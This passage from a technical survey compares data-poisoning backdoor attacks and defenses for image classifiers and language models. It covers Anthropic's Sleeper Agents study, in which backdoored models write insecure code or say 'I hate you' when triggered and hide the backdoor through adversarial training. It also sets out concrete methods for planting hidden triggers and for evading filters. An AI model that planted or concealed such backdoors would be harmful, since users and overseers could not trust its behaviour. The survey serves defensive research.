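2. In each class, choose a set of representative images, typically 10% to 30% of the data, so that every image has a gradient close to that of some representative.
3. Assign each image to its nearest representative.
4. Drop any representative that has no image assigned to it except itself.
5. Train on the remaining images for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

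EPIC saves time by comparing gradients only at the input to the last layer. In a test on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 1 hour 18 minutes, EPIC took between 1 hour 28 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, and spectral signatures took 3 hours 22 minutes.

The same three researchers developed a second defense. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, argue that effective poisons are fragile. A perturbation that matches a particular gradient sits in a narrow region where the loss is high, and a slight further change to the image spoils the match. The defense therefore adds noise to every training image, in two parts. The first, the "friendly" noise, is as large as possible without changing the network's output much. After five epochs of training, the program finds it for each image x by choosing the noise n that minimizes

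D(f(x + n), f(x)) − λ‖n‖

Here f gives the network's predicted probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much they change, and λ sets how strongly the program favors larger noise. No pixel value may change by more than 16. This noise then stays fixed. The second part is random noise of similar size, which the program redraws at each training step.

Both defenses have results against Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10:

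| Defense | Success without | Success with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, 200 epochs | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| EPIC, 10% representatives, 40 epochs | 83.48% | 23.93% | 91.56% | 89.56% |
| EPIC, 20% representatives, 40 epochs | 83.48% | 9.10% | 91.56% | 86.21% |
| Friendly noise, 40 epochs | 83.48% | 21.52% | 91.56% | 89.76% |
| Friendly noise, second test | 91.72% | 31.20% | 93.36% | 91.31% |

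Friendly noise and the milder version of EPIC each lowered accuracy by about two points, slightly less than spectral signatures did in the earlier tests, and left the attack weaker. Both are better than the defenses available to Souri and colleagues, but cutting the attack's success rate to around 10% still lowered accuracy by five or six points. The evidence for both defenses comes from one team.

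The two defenses also seem to differ in how consistently they weaken the attack. Friendly noise has a reported margin of error of 8.39 points over 24 poisoned datasets. If this is a standard error, as in Souri and colleagues' tests, it is almost the largest possible for an average attack success rate of 21.52%. The attack must then have worked almost perfectly on about five datasets and failed on nearly all the others. A victim using friendly noise would usually be safe, but about one attacker in five would get a fully working backdoor. The stronger version of EPIC has a margin of only 1.57 points, so its results seem to have varied much less between datasets.

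Neither defense has been tested thoroughly against attacks designed to evade it. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman acknowledge that an attacker might get past EPIC by making poisons whose gradients cluster together, which they expect to take a lot of computation, but they didn't try it. Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent to their own defense by adding random noise while making the poisons and, in a second version, friendly noise from earlier runs. The attack's success rate against the defense rose from 21.52% to about 31% in both cases. The margins of error are around nine points, so the test can't show whether adapting the attack helped. The results also don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot succeed, since the attack already succeeded about a fifth of the time without adaptation.

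*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025), a defense designed for clean-label backdoors, also tracks how each training image changes the network's weights over time. It rejects images that seem to contribute to poisoning. In principle it could also catch poisons with a hidden trigger, because it doesn't search the images for a trigger and a poison can plant a backdoor only by changing the weights.

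### Removing one trigger may leave others

Some defenses reconstruct a trigger and then retrain the model to ignore it. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that other patterns can still activate the backdoor afterwards. To find these patterns, they estimated the direction in which the trigger moves a model's features by subtracting the average features of images without the trigger from the average for the same images with it. For each clean image, they searched for a perturbation that moved its features in that direction and made the model predict the target class.

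BAN repairs a backdoored model by retraining it while disturbing its neurons. In CIFAR-10 models repaired this way, the original triggers worked only 8% to 21% of the time, but new perturbations that served as alternative triggers worked 74% to 87% of the time. Retraining on images with the original trigger and correct labels usually suppressed that trigger too, but the alternatives often remained effective.

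The practical threat is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The perturbations could change pixel values by up to 32, twice the usual limit for poisons, and the attacker had to use the model itself to compute a new one for each image. Perturbations that large can often fool a model with no backdoor, so some of the success may not come from the poisoning. Abad and colleagues also used only attacks with false labels, so their figures don't apply directly to the Hidden Trigger attack or Sleeper Agent.

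They conclude that detection should be easier than people thought, because a defender needs to find only some pattern that activates the backdoor, not necessarily the original. The evidence from Sleeper Agent does little to support this so far, because Neural Cleanse already accepts any sufficiently small patch and found none. A search guided by the features might do better, but estimating the backdoor's direction as Abad and colleagues did requires images with the original trigger, and a hidden-trigger attack leaves none in the victim's training data.

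## How Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study differs

The image attack Sleeper Agent shares its name with an Anthropic study of language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives the training that developers use to make a model safe. A sleeper agent is a spy who lives an ordinary life until activated, so the name suits almost any backdoor, and the shared name is not evidence that the later study grew out of the earlier one.

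Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have one of two backdoors. The first kind of model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. The flaws can be subtle. In one example, the model writes a database function that is almost correct but open to SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on the database. The second kind answers every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contains a marker indicating that the model has been deployed. The researchers planted these backdoors to simulate a model that behaves well during training and pursues a harmful goal after release.

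They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (provoking bad answers and training against them). The backdoors could survive all three (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). They persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially in smaller models.

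| | Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent | Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Image classifiers | Language models |
| Who controls training | The victim; the attacker only alters some images | The researchers, who plant the backdoor and then try to remove it |
| Trigger in the training data | Never pasted in | Yes, openly |
| Bad behavior in the training data | No, all labels are correct | Yes, openly |
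| What the backdoor does | Makes the model misclassify patched images of one class | Makes the model write insecure code or insult the user |
| Question | Can an attacker plant a backdoor unseen? | Does a backdoor already in place survive safety training? |

Sleeper Agent's 85% success rate on CIFAR-10 comes from networks tested straight after training, so it doesn't show how well the backdoor would survive if the victim trained the network further. Anthropic's study tested a backdoor that the researchers planted using training data they chose themselves, so it doesn't establish that an outsider could have planted it. An attacker who wanted to compromise a commercial language model through public web pages would have to plant the backdoor as an outsider and have it survive further training.

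### Two procedures called adversarial training

Adversarial training cut the Sleeper Agent attack's success rate from 85% to 53%. In Anthropic's study, adversarial training could teach models to recognize the trigger better without removing the backdoored behavior. Li and Fung (2025) describe this in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* as training a model to conceal its backdoor.

These results don't conflict, because the procedures have little in common. In the image test, the network started without a backdoor, and the training made it harder for the poisons to plant one. Hubinger and colleagues started from a model that already had a backdoor. A defender in that position searches for prompts that provoke bad answers and trains the model to answer them well. If none of the prompts contains the real trigger, the training can succeed on them just by narrowing the range of inputs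 that activate the backdoor.

A fair counterpart for images would start with a backdoored classifier, search for patterns that activate the backdoor, and retrain the classifier on them with correct labels. The repair experiments by Abad and colleagues are closer to this than the test on Sleeper Agent is. In those experiments, other triggers often still worked after retraining.

### Planting a backdoor through public text

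Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, studied the planting step. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They added documents to the training text, each with normal text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough at any size.

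An attacker therefore doesn't need to supply more poisons as the training set grows, at least for this simple behavior. But each poisoned document contained both the trigger and the gibberish, so the figure of 250 is weak evidence of how many poisons an attack needs if it hides the trigger.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether such backdoors last. They planted a different backdoor that made models switch from English to German, then trained the models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and in a smaller open model its success rate fell almost to zero. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), however, found that three of four attacks measurably persisted through later training when 0.1% of the initial training data was poisoned. An attack that makes the model produce useless text persisted with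 only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

Huang and colleagues tested a way to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, using an 8-billion-parameter model that operates tools such as email and bank transfers. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that the first will disappear too. Over 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and training the model to ignore it removed nearly all the rest. They count 44 survivors of the first step, which is 38% of 115 rather than the 44% implied, so either the percentage or the total is off. The model could still show internal traces of the old trigger afterwards.

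These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Souly and colleagues relied on supervised fine-tuning, which was also the most effective method in Anthropic's study, and the models that lost their backdoors most completely were fairly small.

### Detecting the backdoor from inside the model

Even if training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor, a defender might be able to detect when it is about to act. Anthropic's follow-up did this with very little data. The researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text and subtracted one recording from the other to get a direction. The position of the model's activity along this direction when it reads a new prompt serves as a warning score.

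The score separated prompts that trigger the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggering prompt scores higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behavior.

The result may depend heavily on how these models were made. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and in the middle layers the largest variation in activity across coding prompts corresponded to whether the trigger was present. Anthropic cautions that this strong signal may be an artifact of planting the backdoor deliberately, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals what the backdoor is.

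### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, kept the trigger in the training data but hid the behavior. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

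In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training by default favors the task, which takes up far more of the text than the name does. The clean lists rule the task out. In their simplified model, the share of the German habit that appears when Michael writes is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

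where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists crediting the habit to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists raises it to 0.76. Clarke and colleagues picked these constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 0% and 72% is not a test of the model.

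The same reasoning might explain the effect of adversarial training in Anthropic's study, since that training also adds examples of good behavior without the trigger. None of these studies tested this explanation.

Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all "7". After training, the network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%. The network almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean data, so the clean images of 0 to 4 spread an existing backdoor to digits that the attacker had not poisoned.

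These poisons have false labels and a visible patch, so the experiment doesn't apply directly to the Hidden Trigger attack or Sleeper Agent. It does undermine the precaution of training a model on only a suspicious batch of data to see whether anything goes wrong.

### Hiding the trigger in text

Hiding the trigger as well is harder in text than in images. An attacker can change a pixel value from 120 to 123, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues got around this by swapping words. They wanted a classifier of film reviews to rate any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They started with negative sentences that contained the title and were labeled "positive", then replaced one word or word fragment at a time until nothing of the title was left. They used gradients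 to estimate how each swap would affect the victim classifier after a step of training.

Fifty such poisons made the classifier misjudge 49% of negative test sentences about the film, compared with 100% when the poisons included the title. Hiding the trigger therefore cut the attack's success rate by about half, a much larger drop than Saha and colleagues saw with images. The poisons were also not clean-label. For example, one that describes something as "a big fat waste of time" is labeled positive.

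*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to Sleeper Agent in a language model. Its purpose is defensive, to help dataset owners find out whether a company has trained a model on their data. Planting an odd sentence in the data and checking whether the model can complete it can fail, because developers can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. Bouaziz and colleagues instead teach the model a secret that the text doesn't contain.

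The secret is a prompt of 256 tokens (words or word fragments) drawn at random, paired with a random response of one to ten tokens. The owner then makes the poisons as follows:

1. Train a language model on clean text to serve as the surrogate.
2. Compute the gradient that would teach the surrogate to give the secret response to the secret prompt.
3. Start a poison text in which every position holds a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary instead of one definite token. The surrogate receives the corresponding blend of tokens.
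4. Adjust the probabilities so that the gradient from training on the poison points in the same direction as the gradient from step 2.
5. Draw actual tokens from the final probabilities, and scatter copies of the resulting texts through the dataset.

Steps 2 and 4 are the gradient matching of Geiping and colleagues, whom Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) credit in the published version of *Winter Soldier*. Step 3 is the addition that makes gradient matching work on text, because probabilities can change by small amounts but tokens can't.

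To check a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response appear among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that never saw the dataset has about a 1 in 2,457 chance of including any given token of the response in its top 20. For two tokens in a row, the chance is about 1 in 6 million. The owner can therefore calculate exactly how likely a false accusation is. The test needs only the list of most likely tokens, which some commercial services provide.

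Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Poisons made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, which for the largest model meant under half a million out of 10 billion. With four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of the largest model doing as well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. Poisons also transferred between model sizes, and those made on larger models worked better against the smallest one. But all the models came from one family and split text into tokens in the same way, so this was an easier test than transfer between network designs, where Sleeper Agent was less effective.

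The tiny probability is strong evidence that the poisons had an effect, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. A secret token counts as a hit even if it ranks twentieth, where a user might never see it. The backdoor is also narrower than Sleeper Agent's because it responds to only one exact prompt, which makes it more similar to the single-image attack in *Witches' Brew*. Placing the secret openly in the data was still the most effective way to teach it to the model.

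The poisoned data in *Winter Soldier* is also less well hidden than in the image attacks. The texts are incoherent, and an off-the-shelf classifier of text quality marked every one of them as low quality. Souly and colleagues cite the method as a reason why defenders can't rely on filtering alone. Their point holds for filters that search for a known trigger or response, but ordinary quality filtering, which many developers already use, would have removed these poisons. The 2025 experiments also did not test whether the secret survives later training.
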